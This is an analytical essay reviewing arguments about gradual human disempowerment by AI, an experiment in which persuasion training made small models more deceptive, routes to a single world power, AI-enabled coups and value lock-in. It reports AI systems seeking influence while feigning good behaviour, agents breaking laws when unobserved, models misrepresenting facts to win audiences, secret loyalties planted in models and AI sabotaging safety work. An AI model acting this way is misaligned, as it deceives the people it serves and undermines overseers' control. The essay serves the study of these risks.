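In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, Paul Christiano argued that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that people can measure. It could more easily help a police force reduce reported crimes than make a city safe. As AI took over more work, society would get better at hitting its targets, while people understood less of what was happening. Christiano also feared that some systems would seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that helped them gain it.

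In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario in which no system has to seek power. Companies first automate their managers' work. Firms that still wait for human decisions are slower and lose business, so soon most firms run themselves and trade mainly with one another. People can no longer tell whether the firms are serving them. Eventually the firms use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. If one company had slowed down, another would have taken its place, so correcting a single system would not have changed the outcome.

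Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection. Agents will vary because firms give them different tasks and rules, developers will copy the designs that do well, and some designs will do better than others. One firm might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can obey the law in most cases and break it when that pays, which is when

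*g* > *pF*

where *g* is the profit from the crime, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is the fine. If the profit is $10,000 and the fine is $50,000, the crime pays when the chance of getting caught is below 20 per cent. With a fine of $1 million, it pays only when the chance is below 1 per cent. The less scrupulous agent's advantage therefore depends on how well the law works.

Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime, so selection could act quickly. At first, though, people would do the selecting. Dogs are friendlier than wolves because people bred the friendlier animals, and buyers might similarly favour obedient AI systems. This might fail because firms under pressure may choose the most effective agent over the one they trust most, and because buyers cannot select against deception they don't notice. If AI systems later designed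 their own successors, people would have even less influence.

### What keeps institutions on people's side

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could lose control of their future through "gradual disempowerment", even if no AI system ever tried to seize control. On their account, economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because people can steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions could not run without human work and cooperation. AI could weaken both people's ability to steer these institutions and the institutions' dependence on people.

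Firms pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because people spend their wages. As Alexander also argued, if machines did all work better and more cheaply, firms would no longer need people as workers or customers, and people would have less say over what the economy produces. People might still get richer for a while, since total output could grow faster than their share of it shrank. But they might eventually have to bid against AI-run firms for land and energy.

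Cultures have also depended on people to pass them on. An ideology that ruined or killed its followers tended to die out with them, so the ideas that lasted were mostly ones that let people live and work. Once AI systems produce and pass on much of a culture, an idea could spread without keeping people alive or productive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that rejects much of the wider argument, accepts this point but adds that people would still choose which cultural products to consume.

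States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, 80 of them from wages and workers' spending. A general strike could cost it 80 per cent of its revenue. If automation raises the total to 300 units, of which workers provide only 6, the same strike would cost it 2 per cent. Soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, while a machine army might obey it. Elections could continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring the results.

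### How one loss could lead to another

The three domains affect one another. Owners of automated firms could use their profits to lobby for laws that favour automation. A government that got most of its revenue from those firms would have little reason to refuse. It could also use AI to influence what citizens believed, which would make opposition harder to organise and so let firms automate faster.

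Whether this ends in a limited loss or a total one depends on how strongly the domains are linked. As a rough model, suppose people first lose *s* points of influence, and every point lost causes a further loss of *r* points elsewhere. If *r* is less than 1, the total loss is

*s* + *rs* + *r*²*s* + … = *s* ÷ (1 − *r*)

An initial loss of 5 points grows to a total of 10 if *r* is 0.5, and to 50 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left.

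Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that makes matters worse by raising *r*, and leave out what lowers it. He finds a slide into catastrophe without serious opposition implausible, because people notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means and organise against it. He also thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". Similarly, even a sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money.

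This is a fair criticism, though Jedlička uses historical comparisons mainly to suggest possibilities and does not estimate how strong resistance would be. Upheaval could also make matters worse, for instance if a frightened government automated its police sooner. Strikes are most powerful while employers still need workers, but people may not yet have lost enough by then to want to strike.

### The "Moloch's Bargain" experiment

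One step in these arguments, that training AI to win over an audience makes it less honest, is easier to test than the others. El and Zou (2025) tested it in *Moloch's Bargain* on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign speeches for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

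Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 characters, who read two versions of each message, gave their thoughts and chose one. In the simpler method, the model being trained learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. A second method, "text feedback", also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. El and Zou then had the trained models compete with the originals on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content.

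The table shows the results of text feedback. An untrained model would win half of its contests against an identical copy, so the gain is the win rate minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
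| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The problem became more common in every row except the last, where Llama won more often and spread less disinformation. Populist language in speeches rose from about 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common. In one sales pitch, a model claimed that a watch case was silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it reported 80 deaths instead of 78.

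The paper's abstract gives a stronger impression than the table. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing from a different training method. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent. The 14 per cent rise was from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of pitches, or about three more in a thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two checks it flagged the same share before and after training. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is much clearer, from about 17 posts to 49.

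Some of the measures are also narrow. The disinformation test checks for figures that aren't in the source, so it would miss a false claim without numbers. The populism test checks for phrases such as "the system is broken", which a candidate might sincerely use. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misrepresentation and populism rose again. On average, though, election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

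Simulated customers may also behave differently from real ones. To check, El and Zou asked 38 people to compare pitches from Llama before and after training. The participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56 per cent), which supports the claim that training made the pitches more persuasive. The result provides little evidence about whether deception would be profitable, because the participants bought nothing and could not discover that a claim was false.

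Deception probably caused only a small part of the gains. Even if Llama won every contest with the 2.6 per cent of pitches that were misleading, that would account for only 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain in its win rate. Unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches, most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better writing. Honest sellers may therefore be able to keep most of the advantage without misleading anyone, but a seller who checks only whether sales have improved might not notice that the model has become less honest.

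### Does honesty pay?

Competition can also reward trustworthiness, because customers who feel cheated may not come back. This challenges the premise that less scrupulous systems win. Suppose there are 100 customers who could each buy five times. An honest seller attracts 50 of them and makes 250 sales. A dishonest seller attracts 56, but a fifth of them leave after their first purchase because they realise they were misled, so it makes only about 235 sales. The dishonest seller would sell more than the honest one only if fewer than about 13 per cent of its customers found out.

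El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem they found. They also suggest that buyers may come to rely on AI assistants. An assistant might check every claim against the manufacturer's specifications, but sellers could also train their models to exploit its weaknesses. Developers can also refuse some kinds of work. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election task, but it did not similarly restrict training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

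The critic of gradual disempowerment makes a similar argument about culture. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, while people who use it well will gain money and status, and others will copy the successful users. But the critic also describes how this could fail. In a market with about 20 leading developers and hundreds of firms adapting their models, many users might prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Truthful assistants would still be sold, but most people would deny they were more truthful. People who saw the danger would use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so their influence would shrink.

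Customers can punish only the faults they notice, as with Alexander's coffee plantation. A buyer will soon notice that a watch case isn't silicone, but a reader may never learn that a death toll was wrong. Someone who enjoys a flattering assistant may not want to know what is wrong with it.

### Would faithful AI warn its users?

A stronger reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that making each AI system faithful to its user would not be enough. It asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power if they had truthful, superintelligent advisers. It argues that the advisers would warn them in time, and that AI could help them negotiate a solution because only a few people would need to agree.

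They would also deal with each other repeatedly. In the earlier table of foragers and farmers, a player who breaks an agreement to forage gains 1 unit immediately, but loses 2 units in every later round if the other side responds by farming forever. Keeping the agreement is better for the player as long as the chance of another round is always more than one in three. This calculation fails if a single breach could be decisive, for example by letting one developer pull far ahead.

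A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* argues that "corrigible" AI would solve the problem. In the sense most relevant here, corrigible AI helps people understand what it is doing and correct it, so it would not let them lose control by accident.

One of the paper's authors answers that AI is built and deployed mostly by companies, government departments and other organisations rather than by individuals, and that these organisations are less devoted to human interests than they seem. An assistant that served a ministry perfectly might help it become independent of the citizens it is supposed to represent. Citizens could have their own assistants, but a government might not allow any that could organise an effective protest.

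A warning may not be enough to protect even the people at the top, just as knowing what was happening to their lake was not enough for the fish farmers. Suppose a faithful AI tells its owner that it can build a more powerful successor, with a 90 per cent chance that the successor will also be faithful. An owner whose rivals are accepting such offers may feel unable to refuse. After ten generations on those terms, the chance that every successor has been faithful is about 35 per cent.

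The critic doubts that AI would stay partly faithful for long. Millions of systems would be working on making AI trustworthy, much faster than people could. If they were already fairly trustworthy, they would probably make their successors more so. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be a deliberate takeover, which is a different problem. The awkward case in between is that systems do whatever earns approval and have no interest in doing the work properly. The critic thinks people would probably notice this, but accepts that it might persist.

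So the reply is strong if reliable AI arrives before competition becomes intense and the people it advises can act on its advice. It is weaker if they must choose between falling behind and trusting systems they can't fully check.

### Is there time to respond?

If the process is gradual, people may be able to deal with it as it happens. The critic argues that they will understand the problem better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them. A sudden takeover would not give them that chance, so the critic would prepare for it first.

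*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues against leaving too much until later, because AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while people still thought at the same speed and many institutions kept to their usual schedules. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. Aligned superintelligence could solve some of the resulting problems, but others would arise before it existed. Agreements to share power might be possible only while nobody knew who would end up with most of it.

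Disempowerment could therefore be slower than a coup but still too fast for a legislature that takes years to pass a law. Acting early also has drawbacks, because people would be guessing at problems they had not yet seen, and a bad rule might be hard to change.

### Would people still own everything?

The critic argues that people could lose their wages without losing economic power, because they could keep their property. If AI systems cannot own anything, all income will go to the humans who own the machines, and AI can invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of computing, as in *The Age of Em*, and governments could tax whatever was left.

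It protects humanity's share of income better than it protects most people's. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to owners. Automation then raises output to 1,000 units, all of which goes to owners. Humans still receive everything, but anyone who lived on wages now receives nothing. A 10 per cent tax would raise 100 units, as much as the whole economy used to produce and enough to make everyone richer. But former workers could no longer strike for a share, and would have to rely on their votes or the owners' generosity.

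In their argument about disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish legal control from real control. They suggest that politicians might still pass laws while AI systems advised them on which to pass, wrote the text and interpreted it afterwards. Shareholders could likewise keep legal control of companies they no longer understood. The critic answers that this is only a problem if the systems serve people badly. Humans can be selfish and incompetent, and refusing to hand decisions to better-motivated AI could be a serious mistake. That seems right, but people would need to know which systems are better motivated and be able to take the decisions back if they were wrong.

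The critic still finds it hard to see how everyone could lose power if AI were reliable. Owners and officials would have strong reasons to stop a race that was about to ruin them, and they would be few enough that a deal would be possible. In notes written after a couple of days' thought, the critic guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite reliable AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unreliable AI. But the owners' small number and control of the machines, which make them safer, would also leave everyone else with very little power over them.

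## How a single power could come to rule the world

If AI left most power with a few governments and company owners, one of them might then dominate the rest. Writers on singletons give this possibility a lot of attention, but they also consider slower routes that need no new technology.

### The trend towards larger units

Bostrom bases his forecast of a singleton partly on the long-term growth of political units, and Assadi finds a similar pattern in biology. At first the most complex organisms were single cells, followed by simple animals such as sponges, then animals with specialised parts, and then social animals such as ants and wolves. If either trend continues for long enough, it ends with one unit at the top.

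Assadi answers that no state has ever ruled everyone, and no organism since the beginning of life has included all the others. The political trend is also less regular than it looks. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. History suggests that larger organisations become workable as technology improves. It is weaker evidence that the last few will merge, because states have often united against outside rivals, and a world state would have none.

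### Handing over power by agreement

National elites might give up power voluntarily, either gradually or all at once. Assadi notes that very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning, and cites Hanson's suggestion that national elites could merge into a global elite that eventually works like a world government. Existing institutions are far from a world government. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it catches trying to build a bomb, but it cannot make them stop.

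Bostrom thinks support for a singleton could grow as global problems become more obvious, and that a catastrophe could speed this up. Governments created the League of Nations and the United Nations in response to world wars, but gave neither organisation the power to tax or disarm its members. A worse war might persuade governments to go further, or it might leave nobody able to organise a world government.

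The push could also come from a movement that doesn't exist yet. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 asking whether one state would ever control the whole Middle East and North Africa. The obvious candidates were the Persian and Byzantine empires, and anyone who considered only those two would have missed the rise of Islam. That expansion relied heavily on conquest, and Assadi thinks a world government would probably also need a mixture of consent and force. It is much easier to imagine nearly every country joining voluntarily than every country doing so.

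### Conquest after uneven growth

One country might conquer the world if its economy grew much faster than the others. According to Assadi, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take China or the United States from about 15 per cent now to, say, 95 per cent.

That would be a much bigger jump than Britain's. In Assadi's figures, British output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15 per cent of world output to about 76 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would require a relative increase of more than a hundredfold.

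*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a smaller estimate for Britain, an eightfold rise. It estimates that a similar rise would take the United States from about 25 per cent of world output to about 70 per cent. The starting figures probably differ because adjusting for local prices lowers the American share.

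Milder growth would take longer to have this effect. The research institute RAND modelled the years from 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster, though it treats this as a scenario, not a prediction. If a country with 25 per cent of world output grew at 5.8 per cent a year while the rest grew at 2 per cent, its share would rise to about 41 per cent after twenty years.

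Stagnation elsewhere could have the same result. If a coalition with half the world's output grew at 2 per cent a year while everyone else's output stayed flat, it would have 88 per cent after a century. But Assadi points out that growth could accelerate in many countries at nearly the same time, which might leave the balance of power largely unchanged.

### The intelligence explosion

AI could create a larger gap if it sped up its own development. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster.

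*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that AI's total research capacity could grow at least 25-fold a year if recent trends continued until it matched human researchers' capacity. Efficiency gains accounted for a factor of ten and additional computing power for a factor of 2.5. The number of human researchers was growing by only about 4 per cent a year.

Better tools don't always cause runaway progress. The photocopier saved researchers time, including those designing the next photocopier, but the effect died out almost immediately. For AI software to keep accelerating its own improvement without more hardware, each doubling of research effort must at least double performance, and this must hold through many doublings. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation improves performance only 1.5-fold, progress soon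 levels off. The paper gives roughly even odds that the feedback would be strong enough.

Faster research could then lead to an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. The paper suggests that industrial output could eventually double every few years or even every few months. A population of fruit flies can double its total weight in less than a week, which indicates that complex self-copying machines might one day grow faster still. But human workers would have to build the first robots, so industry would probably accelerate later and more gradually than software.

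Bostrom argues that a power with a large enough lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depended on. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicted more definitely that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage". To judge such claims, we need to know how much advantage a lead of a few months would give.

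### When a lead becomes decisive

Forethought quotes Bostrom's 2014 definition, under which a power has a decisive strategic advantage if its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The same technological lead may be sufficient against one rival but not against another.

Suppose two rivals follow the same path of growth, with one of them *L* years ahead. If both double in size every *T* years, the leader is always larger by a factor of

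2^(*L*/*T*)

For a lead of six months, this gives:

| Doubling time | Leader's size relative to follower | Leader's share of their combined total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 59% |
| 3 months | 4 | 80% |
| 1 month | 64 | 98% |

In recent history, countries have taken roughly thirty years to double their output, so a six-month lead has meant very little. It would mean a great deal if output doubled every month. But AI research capacity and factories may grow at different speeds. If research capacity doubled every month and the number of factories only every year, a country six months ahead would have 64 times more research capacity than its rival but only 1.4 times as many factories. Whether that was decisive would depend on how much clever design could make up for a shortage of machines.

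With exponential growth, the ratio stays constant. It can increase without limit if growth is hyperbolic, which means that an economy grows faster as it gets larger. Forethought uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the pace. An economy twice as large grows at twice the rate, and output becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1 ÷ *kY*₀. If the leader is *s* years from that date and the follower is *L* years behind on the same curve, the leader is larger by a factor of

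1 + *L*/*s*

As *s* shrinks to zero, the factor becomes infinite. In an invented example, the leader starts with 60 units of output, the follower starts with 40, and *k* is 1/600. The leader's output becomes infinite in year 10, five years before the follower's.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 2 |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 6 |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 51 |

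The follower makes no mistakes and grows faster every year, but it becomes insignificant relative to the leader. This can happen without growth becoming infinite at a fixed date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which output is *e* raised to the power *t*². A leader one period ahead is about 20 times larger than the follower after one period and about 150 times larger after two.

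### What physical limits do to a lead

No real economy can become infinite, so the model must fail before its final date. Land, energy and materials eventually limit growth, and technology may also reach a point where it can hardly improve.

If both rivals have equal resources, they eventually reach the same limit and the leader's advantage disappears. If both double in size every month and the leader is six months ahead, it will be 64 times the follower's size when it reaches the limit, and the follower will catch up six months later. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those months to conquer its rival or take resources the rival needs.

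Forethought thinks space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it can be captured only in space. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, other countries could later copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources between them. It is less clear that a country with 60 per cent of output could take nearly everything. Arriving first would have to give it a strong advantage, and other countries might foresee the danger and try to prevent it.

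These limits may also be a long way off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the world could increase its energy use a hundredfold, or nearly seven doublings, with the sunlight that falls on less than 2 per cent of its oceans or deserts. Solar farms in space could raise energy use more than a billionfold, or about 30 doublings. If output doubled every year, this would take 30 years, and rivals would have plenty of time to respond to a six-month lead. If output doubled every month, the same growth would take two and a half years.

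### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could gain a decisive advantage just by outgrowing the rest of the world, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Forethought finds this fairly plausible, but only if several conditions hold.

The country would need more than half of world output, because countries that trade can grow as a single bloc. If the United States had 25 per cent and the rest of the world traded freely among itself, the other 75 per cent would outgrow it. A country that reached 70 per cent could stop trading without falling behind, and so could a large enough alliance. The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output.

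Cutting off trade would still be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to recreate the Dutch company ASML's knowledge of how to build chip-making machines. Forethought replies that if losing trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have the same share of world output. An economy that doubles every few weeks can also recover quickly.

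Parties might refuse to form a bloc if they foresee that some members could later leave the rest behind. If 51 out of 100 equal parties formed a bloc and left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought's best answers are that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

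Forethought considers it unlikely, but not absurd, that one company could outgrow the world. In its example, a company has a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and $1 trillion of factories and equipment, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the company's equipment doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled once a year, which was Forethought's original guess for the period just after AGI, the company would have about $1.7 trillion by then. Forethought later added that faster doubling is more plausible if a software explosion comes first. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene before a private company could outproduce them.

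### Seizing a leading state from within

A small group could instead take over a country that was already powerful. Automation would make this easier, because a machine army might obey orders that soldiers would refuse.

Suppose a plot needs the support of 20 commanders, each with an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that all 20 agree is about 1 per cent. If one AI system commands the same forces, the plotters need to control only that system.

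Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how plotters might get such control. A head of state could replace officials with AI loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty that persisted after the army adopted it. A few people might also have sole access to AI better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a foreign power could hack an automated army and take command of it, which would be more useful than destroying it.

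A coup produces a singleton only if the captured state can dominate the world, so this route needs two successes. If a plot had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding and the state then had a 20 per cent chance of defeating or outgrowing its rivals, the overall chance would be 2 per cent. But the first success could make the second more likely. Forethought doubts that a democracy would hold back its companies and make everyone poorer to dominate friendly countries. A small group that had seized power might be willing to, and an automated government would help it enforce the decision.

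### Copying and short leads

All the calculations above assume that the follower must make its own discoveries. In practice, followers can copy, and Forethought regards this as the most serious objection to its argument. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for much of their recent history by adopting existing technology. In AI, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek used and improved on American techniques to develop its R1 model.

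Copying limits a leader's advantage. If rivals can reproduce every advance after three months, a country that started a year ahead is in effect three months ahead. If capabilities double every month, its advantage falls from 4,096-fold to eightfold.

Trade would spread physical technology too. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so the first advanced robots might also be abroad, where they would build the next generation. The US government could ban such deals, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

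A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying once AI does the research. No human employees would know the important secrets, human spies could not join a company staffed by AI, and stronger AI would make systems harder to hack. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. The argument about copying is convincing for leaks from laboratories, but less so for robots and other products, because a buyer can take them apart.

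Recent test scores suggest that the leading developers are close together. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, from early September, the company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points each on its index, which combines many AI tests. By the end of the month, it gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* that the Chinese company claimed a score of about 46 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which anyone can download.

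These scores don't measure the gap in months, and they exclude unreleased models. They make it hard to believe that any company is years ahead, but a short lead could still become decisive if growth sped up enough.

### Deterrence and sabotage

Weaker rivals may also be able to defend themselves and refuse to obey a power that has outgrown them economically. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but Assadi observes that its nuclear weapons and the artillery it has aimed at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

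A technical breakthrough could change this. If only one nuclear power could reliably block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals. If every country could block them, Assadi says, the advantage might pass to whoever had the strongest conventional forces. An industrial explosion could also let the leading power build far more weapons than exist now, although a rival might need only a few surviving missiles to deter it.

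Rivals might try to stop the leader before it became dominant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a country may strike first if it expects to lose its ability to retaliate. If the United States were clearly pulling away from China, for instance, China might use force while it still could. Sabotage would be a less extreme response. Hackers could corrupt a rival's AI systems, and agents could damage its power stations or data centres. An attack that delayed the leader by four months would cut a six-month lead to two. With monthly doubling, that would reduce its advantage from 64-fold to fourfold.

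These responses require the rival to notice the danger in time. Rapid improvement in software may be hard to see from outside, whereas fields of new factories and solar panels would be obvious. Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, so its argument shows what a leader could do if others let it continue. I expect the slower, industrial route would provoke more resistance than a sudden advance in software.

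### "God Hates Singletons"

The essay *God Hates Singletons*, in the magazine Palladium, argues that no power could become a stable singleton, however large its lead. It says the singleton hypothesis assumes both that AI can improve itself until it far exceeds human civilisation and that better technology concentrates power. It mainly disputes the second assumption. An agent would have to stay united to rule the world by one set of values, but the essay claims that minds and governments unite only to overcome outside resistance.

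Any large power needs specialised parts, such as armies, intelligence agencies and industries. Even if these parts share the same ultimate values, their practical interests conflict. The power may also need to test rival ways of organising society by building them, and the supporters of each experiment then compete for land and resources. An outside enemy gives all these groups a reason to cooperate. Once a singleton has defeated every enemy, these groups turn on one another. The essay compares this to the myth of Babel.

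An AI might avoid the problem if its parts could prove that they would cooperate. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking for designs with this guarantee. According to the essay, they failed and gave up, and the obstacle is probably mathematical. Gödel's incompleteness theorems and related results limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself.

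Those theorems don't support such a broad conclusion. Alan Turing showed that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but programmers can still prove that many particular programs will. Similarly, designers might build AI systems that can easily check one another, even if no method works for all possible minds. The researchers' failure is evidence that the problem is hard, but not that it is impossible.

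The essay's political argument is stronger, because victory removes one reason for allies to stay together. But a singleton can contain rivals, so conflict between its armies or data centres would not by itself refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis would fail only if at least one faction could break away or overthrow the centre, and even then a conqueror could rule the world until that happened.

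## Whether a singleton could last indefinitely

No government has kept the same aims for more than a small part of human history. To last indefinitely, a singleton would need protection that earlier rulers lacked, and some writers think AGI could provide it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case for this view.

### What value lock-in means

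Finnveden and colleagues define global value lock-in as an event after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than they might have adopted before, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside that set. The term also covers lock-in that eventually ends, as long as it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

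In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord instead defines lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. The two definitions can give different answers when the guardian of a set of values is itself a powerful agent. For example, an AI system might be able to rewrite the constitution it protects but never want to. Finnveden and colleagues would count that as lock-in, because their definition depends only on how likely the change is. They admit that it doesn't distinguish a society that rashly fixed its first ideas from one that had thought for so long that it was unlikely to change its mind.

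"AGI and Lock-In" argues that once AGI exists, people could preserve detailed specifications of many different values without losing any information. It also argues that they could build AGI-run institutions that would, with high probability, pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper does not predict that people will do either.

They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because an institution that accepted complete stagnation could avoid most of what might change its values. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years. They regard the weaker claim that the chance is at least 20 per cent as fairly robust.

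### Why past regimes fell

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Bryan Caplan considers twentieth-century governments that tried to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers. These governments killed over 100 million civilians, but he argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to keep power.

None of the main totalitarian regimes stayed totalitarian for long. In extracts on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

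Caplan's answer centres on succession, because a regime keeps its character only if its next leaders share the founders' convictions. As long as free countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, but what those leaders see abroad may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan says elsewhere on Econlib that the Soviet Union would still exist if Gorbachev had been a self-confident Stalinist. He thinks George Orwell was right that the Soviet system could hold on to power, but wrong that it could perpetuate itself after the revolutionary generation died.

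A world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no foreign rivals to keep up with and no foreign prosperity to hide. Size alone might reduce the problem. Caplan (Econlib, 2021) observes that Luxembourg's government would be in danger if the country were vastly poorer than its neighbours, whereas the rulers of a country so large that its people rarely remember that others exist need not worry. He therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger, and anything that helps solve the problem of succession the great technological danger.

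Succession may matter less than Caplan thinks. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, apparently because most dictators lose power for other reasons first. But that average includes many weak dictators, and Caplan is writing about entrenched parties that changed direction when a leader died, so he and Sandberg could both be right. A forum post on one-world governments, based on an informal look at history, concludes that dictatorships are not very stable and that people shouldn't think of them as attractors. This history is only partly reassuring, because every regime in it depended on human supporters and had neighbours.

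Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. On Econlib (2008), he admits that this involves guesswork and says he has never lost sleep over it. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, also calls the risk significant but improbable.

The estimate would follow, for example, from a 20 per cent chance that such a government arises and a 25 per cent chance that it then lasts a thousand years. Even a government that lasted that long might be far from permanent. If the risk of falling stayed the same, a government with a 25 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years would have a 6 per cent chance of lasting two thousand and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting ten thousand.

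### How AGI could guard a constitution

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a global hegemon could keep a constitution in force indefinitely:

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce the constitution. The AGI could run the government itself. Alternatively, all military and police machines could obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputes, and stop anyone from building machines with other loyalties.
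3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check whether later versions, which have learned from experience, still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to tell the US Supreme Court what they meant.

An AGI could discuss difficult cases with a constitution's founders at length, and people could still consult it long after the founders had died. Written laws have never made this possible. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can now determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies raise, because they recorded too little of their views.

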